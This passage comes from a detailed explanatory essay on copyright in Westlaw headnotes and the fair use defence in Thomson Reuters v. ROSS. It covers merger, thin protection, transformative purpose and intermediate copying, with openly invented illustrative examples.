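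Merger applies the same principle to wording. If there are only one or two ways to put an idea into words, whoever owns the words in effect owns the idea, so copyright does not protect them. In *Pyrotechnics v. XFX* (2022), about a control system for fireworks, the Third Circuit noted that merger would bar protection for any expression in the system's digital messages, because the equipment responded only to those exact messages and a rival had no other way to communicate with it. But in its 2019 case about a banana costume, the court found no merger because there are many other ways to make a costume look like a banana, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Silvertop Associates Inc. v. Kangaroo Manufacturing Inc*.

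In 2025 Bibas treated headnotes like the costume and rejected merger in a few lines, because a point of law can be expressed in many ways. He also rejected a related defence, scènes à faire, which leaves stock elements, such as the damsel in distress in a historical romance, free for everyone to use. He wrote that nothing about an opinion requires anyone to condense it into Westlaw's headnotes.

Bibas did not mention merger in either question he sent to the appeals court. But Montgomery-Reeves noted that the court may consider any ground for reversal in an interlocutory appeal. The panel affirmed, so Bibas's rejection of merger stands. The court's originality ruling also counts against merger, because the court relied on editors' choices of wording, and an editor can choose only if there is more than one way to express a point. But merger also applies when there are only a few ways, so the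 ruling doesn't fully rule it out.

Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit for authors who want their work to reach a wide public, filed a brief supporting ROSS. Three days after the ruling, Dave Hansen argued in its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court "gets merger wrong" and also did fair use a disservice.

In February 2025, the group had responded to Bibas in *The First AI Fair Use Ruling Fails to Persuade*. It argued that he had misunderstood the merger doctrine, and appealed to the nature of human language. The argument has force because a patient writer can reword almost any sentence, so if every rewording counted as a real alternative, merger would almost never apply to prose. Based on the unredacted evidence, the group also thought that headnotes are verbatim copies of opinions with some basic paraphrasing.

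That description does not fit the 2,243 headnotes well, since ROSS's own expert found that they were not close copies of the opinions. Thomson Reuters also has a good reply on merger, since different editors write different headnotes and ROSS conceded that it could have written its questions from the opinions. But this shows only that alternatives exist, not how many there are for any one headnote.

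### Counting the ways to state a rule

Suppose a court holds that a will needs the signatures of two witnesses. An editor could write any of these:

- A will is valid only if two witnesses sign it.
- A will is invalid unless two witnesses sign it.
- Two witnesses must sign a will for it to be valid.
- For a will to be valid, two witnesses must sign it.
- Without the signatures of two witnesses, a will has no effect.

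All five are accurate, and they differ very little. The editor can start with the will or with the witnesses, and can say what makes a will valid or what makes it invalid. But every version needs "will", "two" and "witnesses", because a different number or a looser noun would state a different rule. There are perhaps a dozen natural versions. A publisher that owned all of them could make it awkward for anyone else to state the rule in a sentence, which the merger doctrine is meant to prevent.

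The invented ruling about Mrs Hale's piano leaves more room:

| Headnote | What the editor decided |
|---|---|
| "A landlord may sell a former tenant's abandoned belongings only after giving written notice and waiting thirty days." | To state a limit on landlords |
| "A former tenant has thirty days from written notice to collect belongings before the landlord may sell them." | To state a right of tenants |
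| "Leaving furniture behind does not let a landlord sell it until the tenant has had thirty days' written notice." | To correct a likely mistake, and to cover only furniture |

Headnotes that state the same point of law can differ in more than word order, and each can be useful to a different reader. A competitor who could not copy one of them could easily write another.

Some of this variety, though, comes from the ideas. A rule about "furniture" is narrower than one about "belongings," and copyright does not let anyone own a rule. Once an editor has settled on the broader rule, with the written notice and the thirty days, there are fewer ways to write it. The number of alternatives therefore depends on how narrowly a court defines the idea. There are plenty if the idea is what the case says about abandoned property, but perhaps ten or twenty good ones if it is the exact rule in the first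 headnote.

ROSS's critics also answer that even if Thomson Reuters owned every paraphrase of a judge's sentence, anyone could still use the sentence itself, so the company could never monopolise the rule. This argument is strongest when the sentence makes sense on its own. But the judge in the piano case wrote that the landlord "could not sell it", and anyone who wants to explain the rule without the rest of the opinion has to reword that phrase.

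Bibas's answer was probably right for headnotes that condense or combine passages, but he reached it too quickly for the shortest ones. He examined the headnotes one by one to decide whether ROSS had copied them, but he rejected merger for all of them at once. Some of the 2,243 headnotes may be closer to the rule about wills than to the one about the piano.

### Why it matters who wrote the summary

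The government edicts doctrine depends on the author rather than the number of possible wordings. In *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834), the Supreme Court said that no reporter could own the opinions that its judges delivered. (A reporter here is the person who compiles and publishes a court's decisions.)

In two 1888 cases, the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to headnotes and reached different results because different people had written them. In *Banks v. Manchester*, Ohio judges had written the headnotes as well as the opinions. The Court held that nobody could own either, since the public pays judges for their work and everyone needs access to the law. In *Callaghan v. Myers*, a reporter in Illinois had written the headnotes himself, and the Court allowed copyright in what he had added.

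Thomson Reuters relied on this history in its appeal brief, under a heading stating that the Supreme Court has held headnotes copyrightable. *Callaghan* is good authority for the general point, but it does not show that every headnote qualifies. The Court decided it a century before *Feist* and spoke of protecting the reporter's intellectual labour, but under *Feist* labour without creativity is not enough for copyright.

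*Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020) looked more promising for ROSS. Georgia published its laws with annotations, including summaries of court decisions, that Lexis had drafted under a contract with a state commission. When the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org put the annotated code online, Georgia sued for copyright infringement. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the state, although the annotations had no legal force. It treated the commission as their author and as an arm of the legislature, and legislators cannot hold copyright in what they write in their official role.

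A summary of a court decision can be free of copyright even though it is not law, but no legislature or court commissions Westlaw's headnotes. The American National Standards Institute (2025), which filed a brief for Thomson Reuters with other organisations, argued that ROSS had misapplied *Banks* and that the doctrine does not cover works by private authors. That seems right, and the Georgia ruling supports it, because the Court distinguished officials with power to make or interpret the law from people without it. Ritti and Whitford report that the panel touched on the doctrine at oral argument, but that it was not a main focus of the hearing.

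A privately written text can also become law. Legislatures often write technical standards into building codes, for example. In April 2026, in the *UpCodes* case, the Third Circuit upheld a ruling that a company was likely to succeed in its fair use defence for publishing such standards, according to Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*. Days later Thomson Reuters (2026) wrote to the court to argue that its own case was different, noting that "headnotes are not the law". Unlike a standard adopted into law, a headnote binds nobody, and if it misstates an opinion, the opinion governs.

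### The libraries' objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a civil liberties group, filed a brief supporting ROSS together with two library associations, the Internet Archive, Public Knowledge and Public.Resource.Org. The groups accepted that publishers can own their original additions to opinions. But they argued that a typical headnote adds almost nothing to the opinion, so copyright in it gives a private company control over the law itself.

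The brief makes two arguments for this. The first is that the holding of a case is a fact, so a headnote merely states one fact. The second is that even if editors add some expression, merger prevents them from owning a judge's key language or a close paraphrase of it. In 2020, a federal trial court in New York applied merger to model building codes that differed slightly from the laws based on them. That precedent supports the second argument because it shows that a few changed words do not always defeat merger. The groups also quoted an appeals court's view that policy should "weigh heavily" in merger cases.

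The brief's example is a headnote for *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court's best-known decision on libel and the press. The Court described the country's deep commitment to public debate that is "uninhibited, robust, and wide-open". Westlaw's headnote repeats the passage nearly word for word. The brief counts four changed words, though the editor also cut the opening of the judge's sentence. Lexis's editors picked the same passage but dropped the reference to a national commitment. The passage was an obvious choice, since 1,117 cases on Westlaw cite it.

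The example is persuasive about that headnote. Thomson Reuters owns at most a few small edits in it. But the brief says its authors do not know whether the headnote is one of the 2,243, and it probably isn't, because Bibas left out headnotes that track the opinion this closely.

Bibas answered the concern about access by saying that opinions are freely available and that ROSS could have created its own material or paid LegalEase to do so. That protects access to the text of the law, but it does less to address the groups' wider worry that people also need tools to find the relevant text among millions of opinions, and that copyright in headnotes makes those tools more expensive to build.

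### What thin protection leaves free

A court can also uphold Thomson Reuters's copyright but treat it as "thin," the legal term for protection of a work that contains little original expression among a lot of facts or borrowed text. A thin copyright covers only what the author added, and only a very close copy infringes it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that any copyright in a headnote should cover only the editor's changes to the judge's words.

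Before the ruling, Anna Chauvet, a partner at the law firm Finnegan, said in comments the firm published that she thought the court might choose this course. "There are only so many ways to explain a legal doctrine accurately," she said, so other works, including the bulk memos, might closely resemble a headnote without infringing.

The strictest version of the test comes from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Apple v. Microsoft* (1994), a dispute over the look of computer screens, it required a copy to be virtually identical. ROSS wanted Bibas to apply this test, but he used a more flexible version of it. The choice matters most for questions that keep a headnote's content but rearrange it. Here are three possible memo questions based on the first piano headnote:

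| Memo question | What it takes from the headnote | Likely result if protection is thin |
|---|---|---|
| "May a landlord sell a former tenant's abandoned belongings only after giving written notice and waiting thirty days?" | Every word | Infringes |
| "Must a landlord give written notice and wait thirty days before selling belongings that a former tenant abandoned?" | Most of the words, in a new structure | Free to use |
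| "How long must a landlord wait before selling what a tenant left behind?" | Part of the rule and little of the wording | Free to use |

The second question might go to a jury under an ordinary test of substantial similarity, but ROSS would have a good chance of winning without a jury under the Ninth Circuit's test.

The choice of test probably changed little for the 2,243 headnotes, because Bibas ruled only on those where the similarity was obvious. It could matter much more at trial, because in the batch of 2,830 alone he left 587 for the jury, and these are presumably the less obvious cases.

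The thinness of a copyright also matters to fair use, under the second factor, the nature of the work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted this to decide the case. It argued that Bibas had found the factor favoured ROSS but then treated it as almost irrelevant, although the Third Circuit had overturned a fair use ruling in 2011 for discounting the same factor. The appeals court found that the factor favoured ROSS only slightly and that the other three favoured Thomson Reuters.

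## Whether training an AI gave the copying a new purpose

ROSS could still win on fair use even if the headnotes were original and its contractors had copied thousands of them. It relied mainly on the first factor, the purpose and character of the use. According to the Third Circuit's *Transcript from the audio recording of the oral argument* (2026), Judge Restrepo asked ROSS's lawyer, Davies, about market harm almost as soon as Davies began. Davies wanted to start with purpose, and said ROSS's use was so "transformational" that it also narrowed the question of market harm.

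### How different the purpose has to be

The idea of transformative use comes from a 1990 article by Pierre Leval, a federal judge in New York. The Supreme Court adopted it in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". The group sold its recording, so the use was commercial, but it had copied the song to make fun of it. The Court said that the more transformative a use is, the less its commercial nature counts against the copier.

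Some lower courts later treated almost any new meaning or style as transformative. The Supreme Court held in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) that a new meaning or style alone was not enough.

Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later, *Vanity Fair* licensed the photograph for $400 so that Andy Warhol could base one illustration on it. Warhol made a series of portraits from it. When Prince died in 2016, the Warhol Foundation charged the magazine company Condé Nast $10,000 to print an orange portrait from the series on the cover of a tribute issue, and Goldsmith received nothing.

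The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the first factor favoured Goldsmith. Warhol had changed the picture a great deal, but his foundation licensed it for the same purpose as Goldsmith's photographs, to illustrate a magazine story about Prince. The Court ruled only on that licence, not on whether Warhol could make the portraits or a museum could display them.

Justice Sotomayor contrasted the Prince portraits with Warhol's paintings of soup cans. Warhol took a label that Campbell's uses to sell soup and used it to comment on consumer culture, and people don't buy the paintings as a substitute for the soup.

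Under *Warhol*, a difference in purpose is a matter of degree, and judges weigh it against other considerations, including whether the copier is making money. If the purposes are the same or highly similar and the use is commercial, the first factor will probably favour the owner unless the copier has some other justification. One reason is that authors also control adaptations of their work, so a studio has to buy the rights to a novel even if its film adds a lot.

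ROSS was a business, so it needed either a substantially different purpose or a good reason for copying. Montgomery-Reeves wrote, in words close to the Supreme Court's, that ROSS wanted to be a direct competitor and used the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose".

### The court's argument

Brinsa gives a detailed account of the panel's reasoning, which comes down to this:

1. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law.
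2. ROSS used headnotes to build a platform that helps people find relevant law.
3. ROSS used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to its customers. This "arguably" makes a slight difference, but the ultimate purpose is the same.
4. ROSS's use was therefore "minimally transformative, at best".

The court also found no other justification for the copying, because ROSS could have written its questions from opinions that anyone may copy.

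The premise about Westlaw is hard to dispute, since Davies himself told the judges that people use headnotes as indexes. ROSS could not really deny that its own product also helped lawyers find law. The argument therefore depends on whether "helping people find relevant law" accurately describes what each company did with the headnotes.

Bibas had reached a similar conclusion in 2025. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, he found that ROSS used the headnotes "as AI data to create a legal research tool to compete with Westlaw".

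In 2023 Bibas left this factor to a jury because the two sides disputed what ROSS's system had learned. He thought then that the use would be transformative if the system had only studied the language of the headnotes to find good quotations from opinions, but not if ROSS had used the headnotes to reproduce the editors' creative drafting. But if the finished product's purpose is what counts, what the program learned hardly matters, and a jury has much less to decide.

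### Describing ROSS's purpose narrowly and broadly

A lawyer can make almost any use look new by describing it in detail, or make it look familiar by leaving the details out. ROSS's use could fit any of these descriptions:

| Level of detail | What Westlaw uses a headnote for | What ROSS used it for | Same purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | To tell a lawyer what a case decided | To give a ranking program a sample question | No |
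| Fairly narrow | To lead a lawyer from a point of law to a passage about it | To teach a program to lead lawyers from a question to a passage that answers it | Mostly |
| The court's description | To help people find relevant law | To build a platform that helps people find relevant law | Yes |
| Very broad | To help lawyers do their work | To help lawyers do their work | Yes |

The very broad description can't be right, because it would also cover someone who copied headnotes to train dictation software for lawyers, which no law firm would use in place of Westlaw.

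The very narrow description has the opposite problem, since any copier can describe a technical step as its purpose. A pirate site could say that it copies textbooks to fill a database. The questions presented in the appeal use this kind of description, as listed on *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a page of ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright suits. They refer to ROSS's "internal use" of headnotes in memos for a search engine "that produced only non-infringing outputs". The wording identifies it as a legal search engine but otherwise leaves out what it was for.

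ROSS does badly under both of the remaining descriptions, the two in the middle. But even the fairly narrow one favors Thomson Reuters. On Westlaw, a headnote about wills leads a lawyer to a case about wills. ROSS instead used the headnote, along with thousands of others, to teach a program to tell a good answer from a bad one.

Davies made this argument at the hearing. He said ROSS had trained its system on a tiny share of Westlaw's headnotes, but the system could answer any sort of legal question because it had learned how legal words relate to each other. He called this teaching it "how to think like a lawyer". The phrase overstates what a model that ranks passages does, but the difference he described is real, and "arguably" seems a grudging way to acknowledge it.

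Thomson Reuters had also used headnotes to train WestSearch Plus, an AI search function on Westlaw, as Montgomery-Reeves mentioned in the opinion's account of the facts. This was a problem for ROSS, because even if its purpose was "to train legal search software", Thomson Reuters had the same purpose. When the judge asked about this at the hearing, Davies replied that WestSearch Plus used headnotes only to reach other headnotes, not to find opinions. Montgomery-Reeves did not understand the answer, and he repeated it. Brinsa does not mention WestSearch Plus in describing the court's reasoning on the first factor, so it may not have mattered much to that reasoning.

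*Warhol* gives some guidance on how specifically to describe a purpose. The Supreme Court chose the description that mattered to the buyer, a magazine that needed a portrait of Prince. It could have said instead that Goldsmith and Warhol both made pictures, which would have been too broad, or that Warhol wanted to show how fame turns a person into an icon. ROSS's buyers were law firms that needed a way to find cases. According to Montgomery-Reeves, some firms switched from Westlaw to ROSS. On this approach, the panel's description is about right.

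The comparison is imperfect because Condé Nast was choosing between a picture and one Warhol had based on it, while a law firm was choosing between two research platforms, and headnotes are only part of Westlaw. Davies also pointed out that in cases like *Warhol* the copier reproduces the work for the public, whereas ROSS's customers saw only quotations from opinions.

Matthew Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) raised a related objection to the trial court's ruling. Sag, a law professor at Emory University, found it "puzzling" that Bibas said the use was not transformative but accepted, under the third factor, that ROSS's output did not replicate the headnotes.

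These two findings are compatible, because what customers see shows how much of the original reaches them, while the first factor also concerns why the copier made the copy. For example, a company could copy a rival's confidential price list, show it to nobody, and use it to undercut the rival. Sag's point still has some force, because a copy that nobody reads is less likely to replace the original directly, and the Supreme Court in *Warhol* tied the first factor to that kind of replacement.

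The panel's approach makes the product matter more than the training. LegalEase graded its answers from "great" to "irrelevant", so the same memos might have helped to train software that marks law students' exam answers. The contractors would have copied the same words, but ROSS would have had a much better case on the first factor because the product would not have been a way of finding law. ROSS might still have needed to explain why it used Westlaw's headnotes instead of writing its own questions.

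### What the judges asked ROSS

Bove spent several minutes of the hearing trying to find out how ROSS's product differed from Westlaw. He first asked why the product was transformative and not "just a different type of legal search engine". Davies talked about the memos. Bove said he was asking about the finished product, and Davies replied that the law is concerned with the copyrighted work. Bove asked whether Davies just didn't want to answer.

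Davies then agreed that the two products competed, telling Restrepo, "It's a direct competitor, and that's great." He added that copyright law is not meant to prevent competition. Bove asked again how ROSS compared with "what happens when I log into Westlaw in the morning". Davies brought up Warhol's pictures. Bove said, "There's a lot of dancing going on right now," and repeated the question.

This time Davies conceded that for a user who wants to find a case, "at some level, they're the same". He went on to list some differences:

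- A user could ask ROSS a question in ordinary language.
- ROSS answered only with quotations from judicial opinions.
- Inside the system, ROSS represented legal language as numbers.

The list did not help him much, because Westlaw had offered plain-language search before ROSS existed and also shows its users the text of opinions. A lawyer using ROSS would never notice how the system represented language. Restrepo asked how any of this was transformational from the user's perspective. Davies answered that the test is what the copier did with the original work. He added that trial courts elsewhere had called AI training "spectacularly transformational", though those rulings concerned generative AI.

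ROSS had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, so Davies could not credibly deny that the products did the same job. He might have done better to stress that many lawyers also read headnotes to learn quickly what a case decided, whereas ROSS offered no summaries at all. He came close to this argument when he described headnotes as a way "to try to understand an opinion", but in the same sentence he called them indexes, which made them sound much more like a search engine.

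Montgomery-Reeves later asked what should happen if the first and fourth factors favored Thomson Reuters and the other two favored ROSS. Davies said ROSS should win, and noted that the Supreme Court had begun with the second factor in *Google v. Oracle*.

Ritti and Whitford report that Cendali, representing Thomson Reuters, urged the judges to look at the purpose of the copying rather than the technology. The opinion follows that approach closely.

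### Google Books and the building codes

ROSS relied on earlier cases in which companies had copied entire works and still had a good claim to fair use. The best known is *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which Leval wrote the opinion for the Second Circuit. ROSS also relied on *ASTM v. UpCodes*, which the Third Circuit had decided on April 7, 2026, while ROSS's appeal was pending. The three uses compare as follows:

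| | Google Books | UpCodes | ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company copied | Whole books | Technical standards that building codes had adopted | Headnotes |
| What its users saw | Short extracts | The standards themselves | Passages from judicial opinions |
| What the original was for | Reading | Setting standards for an industry | Summarising and finding points of law |
| What the copy was for | Finding books that mention a word or phrase | Letting people read the law | Training a tool that finds law |
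| Could the company have done without it? | No, because the index needs the full text | No, because the exact words had become law | Yes, by writing questions from the opinions |

Google had scanned more than 20 million books, many still in copyright, without asking their authors. Anyone could search the scans for a word and see which books contained it and how often. For each search, Google showed up to three "snippets" from a book, usually about an eighth of a page long, and it blocked parts of every book so that nobody could piece it together. The Second Circuit held that the search tool was highly transformative because it gave people information about books without letting them read the books.

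ROSS showed its users even less of what it had copied than Google did. If the first factor depended only on what users saw, ROSS would have had the stronger case. It could also argue that, like Google, it had built a search tool.

The panel distinguished *Google Books* based on each tool's purpose. According to Brinsa, the court said Google's search had a different purpose from reading the books and could even lead people to buy them. ROSS's tool did not send anyone to Westlaw, and ROSS admitted it was meant to replace Westlaw.

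Novelists write books for people to read, and Google Books made them searchable. Thomson Reuters writes headnotes partly to make opinions searchable, and ROSS used them to make opinions searchable in another way. Google would have had a weaker fair use defense if it had copied the index cards of a company that already sold a book-finding service. Whether Google Books helped sell books is a question about the market, which belongs to the fourth factor, and its purpose would still have been different if it had sold none.

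*UpCodes* is harder to set aside. ASTM writes technical standards, for instance for building materials. The International Building Code refers to many of these standards, and governments across the US have adopted that code as law. UpCodes, a for-profit company, put the standards online without ASTM's permission. The Third Circuit sided with UpCodes and pointed to a similar 2023 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, according to Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026).

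In the 2023 case, the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org had posted standards written by ASTM and other organisations. The Washington court thought the two sides had different purposes. The organisations wrote the standards to set out good practice in their industries, and the nonprofit posted them so that people could read the law.

This way of describing purpose is narrow, and it could have helped ROSS. The words were identical, and an engineer might have read either copy for the same reason. A broader description would have given both sides the same purpose, publishing building standards. If a court can find a new purpose in an exact copy that readers see in full, ROSS could fairly ask why it should not find one in a copy that only a machine used. Davies opened his argument by saying that *UpCodes* required the panel to reverse Bibas's ruling. He later told the judges that the difference in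 purpose was "dramatic" under *UpCodes*.

Before the hearing, Cendali (2026) argued in *Response to ROSS's Fed. R. App. P.28(j) Letter* that *UpCodes* supports Thomson Reuters rather than ROSS, and addressed transformative use first.

Brinsa describes how the panel distinguished *Google Books* and the software cases, in which copying was necessary to make programs work together, but does not mention *UpCodes*. The panel included Restrepo, who wrote *UpCodes*, and cannot have thought that decision required it to rule for ROSS.

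The best way to reconcile the two cases is to ask whether each company needed the copyrighted words. A builder who must comply with a standard has to read its exact text, because a paraphrase might get a measurement or a condition wrong. Nobody has to comply with headnotes, and ROSS had conceded that it could have managed without them.

### A reason for copying this particular work

Fifteen law professors supported Thomson Reuters on this point, arguing in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025) that fair use requires a justification for the copying. The argument fits *Warhol* well. A parody has to borrow from the song it mocks so that listeners recognize the target. But a comedian who borrows the same tune to mock a politician could have used another one, and so needs a better justification for copying instead of writing or licensing a tune.

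How specifically the purpose is described also matters less when the copying must be justified. Even if training a ranking model was a moderately new purpose, ROSS would have to explain why it needed Thomson Reuters's sentences. The contractors explained that headnotes were "an easy way" to frame the questions.

Not everyone accepts that a copier must need the particular work. Google could have built a smaller index from books whose copyright had expired, but it would have been much worse. Whether a copy is necessary therefore depends on what the copier is trying to make, which again raises some of the difficulty of how to describe a purpose. ROSS's case is easier to decide than Google's because nobody has shown that questions written from the opinions would have made its search engine worse, though they would probably have cost more.

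Authors Alliance thinks the panel's ruling was bad for fair use, and there is at least one good reason to worry about its effect on the first factor. New products often compete with old ones, and a court can nearly always describe a purpose broad enough to cover both. If that were enough to rule out a transformative use, a competitor could rarely show one, however inventive its product was. Yet courts have allowed competitors to copy in the past, most clearly in the software cases.

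The panel relied on the lack of any need to copy as well as on the comparison of ultimate purposes, so a competitor with a strong reason to use a particular work could still argue that its use was justified. But a judge who quotes only the comparison of purposes could easily apply the ruling too broadly.

### Whether it mattered that ROSS had behaved badly

Besides asking Thomson Reuters for a licence, ROSS tried to get into Westlaw by less open means. Brinsa reports that Montgomery-Reeves described three of these attempts in a footnote:

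- ROSS tried to use the login details of a law firm that had invested in it, after learning that this would break Westlaw's terms.
- An employee asked about getting an account while posing as a lawyer who worked alone.
- Another employee used a student account and hid the fact that he worked for a competitor.

The court said that, to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use, it counted against ROSS.

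The court had reason to be cautious, because the Supreme Court has given good faith less weight over time. In the 1985 case over President Ford's memoirs, it counted against *The Nation* magazine that its editor had knowingly used a stolen manuscript. In *Campbell*, it said that 2 Live Crew's request for a licence, which the publisher had refused, did not count against the group, because a fair use needs no permission and a request may only be an attempt to avoid a lawsuit. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Court doubted whether bad faith has any role in fair use.

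ROSS's request for a licence should therefore not count against it. Posing as someone else is worse than asking for a licence and being refused. But the footnote has little bearing on whether the copying was fair, since the headnotes in the memos came through LegalEase, a Westlaw customer. An honest company that had copied the same headnotes to build the same product would almost certainly have lost as well.

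## Copying that users never see, and how much was needed

In another argument about purpose, ROSS told Bibas that it had copied headnotes only at an intermediate step, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. ROSS turned the memos into numbers, trained its model on them, and showed customers only judicial opinions.

Intermediate copying means making copies while building a product that the product's users never see. For example, a publisher might photocopy a rival's textbook, study the photocopies while planning its own textbook, and then shred them. The photocopies could still infringe, because US law gives the copyright owner control over making copies as well as selling them. The publisher would need a defence, and fair use is the obvious one.

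### What the software companies copied

Courts have accepted that defence several times in software disputes. Programmers write software in languages that people can read, but a customer usually gets only object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. An engineer who wants to know how someone else's program works may have to copy the object code and use other software to make it readable.

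In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the game maker Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console. Sega offered licences, but the terms would have made Sega the only manufacturer of Accolade's games. Accolade instead bought a console and three game cartridges, copied the code from the cartridges and compared the three programs to see which instructions the console required. It described those requirements in a manual, which its programmers used to write their own games.

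The only Sega code in Accolade's finished games was about 20 bytes that unlocked newer consoles, in games of at least 500,000 bytes. The Ninth Circuit held that the intermediate copies could infringe even if the finished games did not. But it accepted the fair use defence because Accolade had a legitimate reason to learn how the console worked, and copying the code was the only way to find out.

*Sony v. Connectix* (2000) was about a program that let people play PlayStation games on an Apple computer. Connectix's engineers repeatedly copied the PlayStation's BIOS, the built-in software that operates the console, and ran it to see how it behaved. They then wrote their own version, and the product they sold contained none of Sony's code. The Ninth Circuit again found fair use.

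Sony v. Connectix was ROSS's best precedent. Connectix competed directly with Sony, since its customers could play PlayStation games without buying a PlayStation. The Ninth Circuit still ruled for Connectix, calling it a legitimate competitor and its product "modestly transformative". That description is only slightly more favorable than the Third Circuit's "minimally transformative, at best".

*Google v. Oracle* (2021) differs from the other cases. Oracle objected to Google's use of 37 packages of the Java programming interface in Android, its operating system for phones, according to a 2018 appeals court ruling that Google (2019) attached to its petition to the Supreme Court. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of "declaring code", which work as labels that programmers type to call up ready-made tasks, such as picking the larger of two numbers. Google wrote its own code to perform the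 tasks but kept Java's labels so that programmers who already knew them could write apps for Android.

The copied lines stayed in Android, so this was not intermediate copying. Google also did not strictly need them, because it could have invented its own labels and let programmers learn those. The 2018 ruling went against Google, but the Supreme Court reversed it by six votes to two.

### Why ten million opinions counted against ROSS

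The appeals court distinguished all of these cases. Brinsa reports that the court saw them as involving copying that was necessary to reach the unprotected, functional parts of a program and make programs work together. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. ROSS already had about ten million judicial opinions from which its contractors could have written the questions, but they used headnotes because it was faster.

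The judges had pursued this point at the hearing. In *Sega* and *Connectix*, engineers could not read the object code, so they had to copy it. But according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the panel stressed that ROSS's staff could simply read an opinion. Ritti and Whitford report that Bove drew the same contrast, noting that ROSS already had the opinions and chose not to use them.

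ROSS replied that the law requires only a legitimate purpose, not strict necessity, and that a start-up is short of time. According to Sterne Kessler, a judge said the argument about time "sounds very commercial".

Under *Google v. Oracle*, ROSS was probably right that copying need not be strictly necessary to be fair use. But time pressure was a poor justification. Almost every business wants to finish sooner, so if that justified copying, any competitor could copy whatever saved it work.

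A better argument for ROSS would have compared what it wanted from the headnotes with what Accolade wanted from the cartridges. Accolade wanted to learn the console's requirements, which copyright does not protect, and had no use for Sega's characters or scenery. ROSS could say that it likewise wanted only to learn which passages answer which questions and had no use for the editors' prose.

The comparison with Accolade has some merit, since opinions don't come with questions attached and someone has to write them. But ROSS had little need for the headnotes' wording. A contractor could have read a headnote, followed its link to the passage in the opinion and written a new question about that passage. This would have saved a good deal of research without reusing the editor's sentence, though it might still have breached Westlaw's terms of use, which is a contract issue. Accolade had no comparable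 way to learn the console's requirements without copying the code.

ROSS's product also didn't have to work with Westlaw. Lawyers could use its search engine without opening Westlaw, whereas a Genesis game is useless if it doesn't run on a Genesis.

### How Bibas set the same cases aside

In 2023 Bibas thought the software cases might help ROSS, depending on what its system had learned from the headnotes. By 2025 he thought they did not, for two reasons that Sag sets out. Unlike this case, they concerned computer code, and the copying in them was "necessary for competitors to innovate".

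The first reason is the weaker one on its own. Courts give software less protection because programs are functional as well as expressive, and others are free to use the functional parts. But the fair use statute does not limit intermediate copying to software. A historian who photographs a whole diary to extract dates also makes copies that no reader will see, and few people would reject the historian's defence merely because a diary is not a program.

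Bibas's second reason is close to the appeals court's. He applied a test from *Warhol*, whether the copying was "reasonably necessary" to achieve the new purpose, and found that it was not. He wrote that this case involved no computer code whose underlying ideas ROSS could reach only by copying the expression.

As Brinsa describes it, the panel relied on what the copying made possible and whether ROSS had an alternative. This is the better basis because it explains why the companies in the software cases won and ROSS lost, and it could apply equally to a database, a map or a photograph.

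But "necessary" is a poor description of the copying in *Google v. Oracle*, a problem Sag hinted at in his criticism of Bibas. Oracle argued that Google needed only 170 of the copied lines to make the Java language usable. The Supreme Court found this view of Google's aim too narrow, because Google wanted to let programmers use the skills they already had. Given that aim, the other lines were necessary too. ROSS could similarly argue that its aim was to build a good search engine quickly and cheaply. But ROSS's copying mainly saved ROSS money, whereas Google's spared thousands of outside programmers from retraining.

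### When the free alternative is much worse or much dearer

The court's sentence contrasts necessity with ease, but many developers will be somewhere between the two because they have a free alternative that is bad or expensive to use.

Take expense first. ROSS paid about $40 a memo. Nobody has published an estimate of what the memos would have cost if the contractors had written every question from an opinion, so these multiples are invented:

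| Cost compared with copying headnotes | Price per memo | Total for 25,000 memos |
|---|---|---|
| The same | $40 | $1 million |
| Double | $80 | $2 million |
| Ten times | $400 | $10 million |

If the alternative to copying would have cost twice as much, copying was a convenience. ROSS would have had to spend another million dollars, which is painful for a start-up but an ordinary price for raw material. If the alternative would have cost ten times as much, the memos alone would have used up more than the $8.7 million that ROSS raised from investors in 2017. ROSS could then have argued that, for a company of its size, the alternative existed only in theory.

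That still seems a weak defence. If it worked, a poor company could copy a work that a rich one could not, and the most laborious works would be the easiest to justify copying because they cost the most to replace. A more sensible test would be whether the alternative is unavailable to any reasonable developer. ROSS would probably have failed that test too, because a headnote summarises one point in one opinion, and a lawyer can read the passage and write a question about it without unusual skill.

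In *Connectix*, Sony complained that the engineers had copied its BIOS more often than they needed to. The Ninth Circuit answered that engineers should not have to choose the less efficient of two methods when both involve copying. ROSS, however, had a method that involved no copying of headnotes, so this part of *Connectix* does not apply to it.

The poor quality of the alternatives is a better excuse for copying than their expense. Suppose a developer wants software that picks out angry customer emails so that staff can answer them first. Anyone in the US may freely use letters published before 1931, but those letters contain no complaints about frozen apps or lost passwords. A program trained only on them would do the job badly, so the developer clearly needs modern writing.

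It does not need any particular person's writing, though, so a strict rule gives the wrong result. Any author who sued could say the developer should have used somebody else's emails. Each would be right, but if they all won, the developer would be left with only the letters from before 1931. Accolade did not have this problem, because it could learn how Sega's console worked only from Sega's code.

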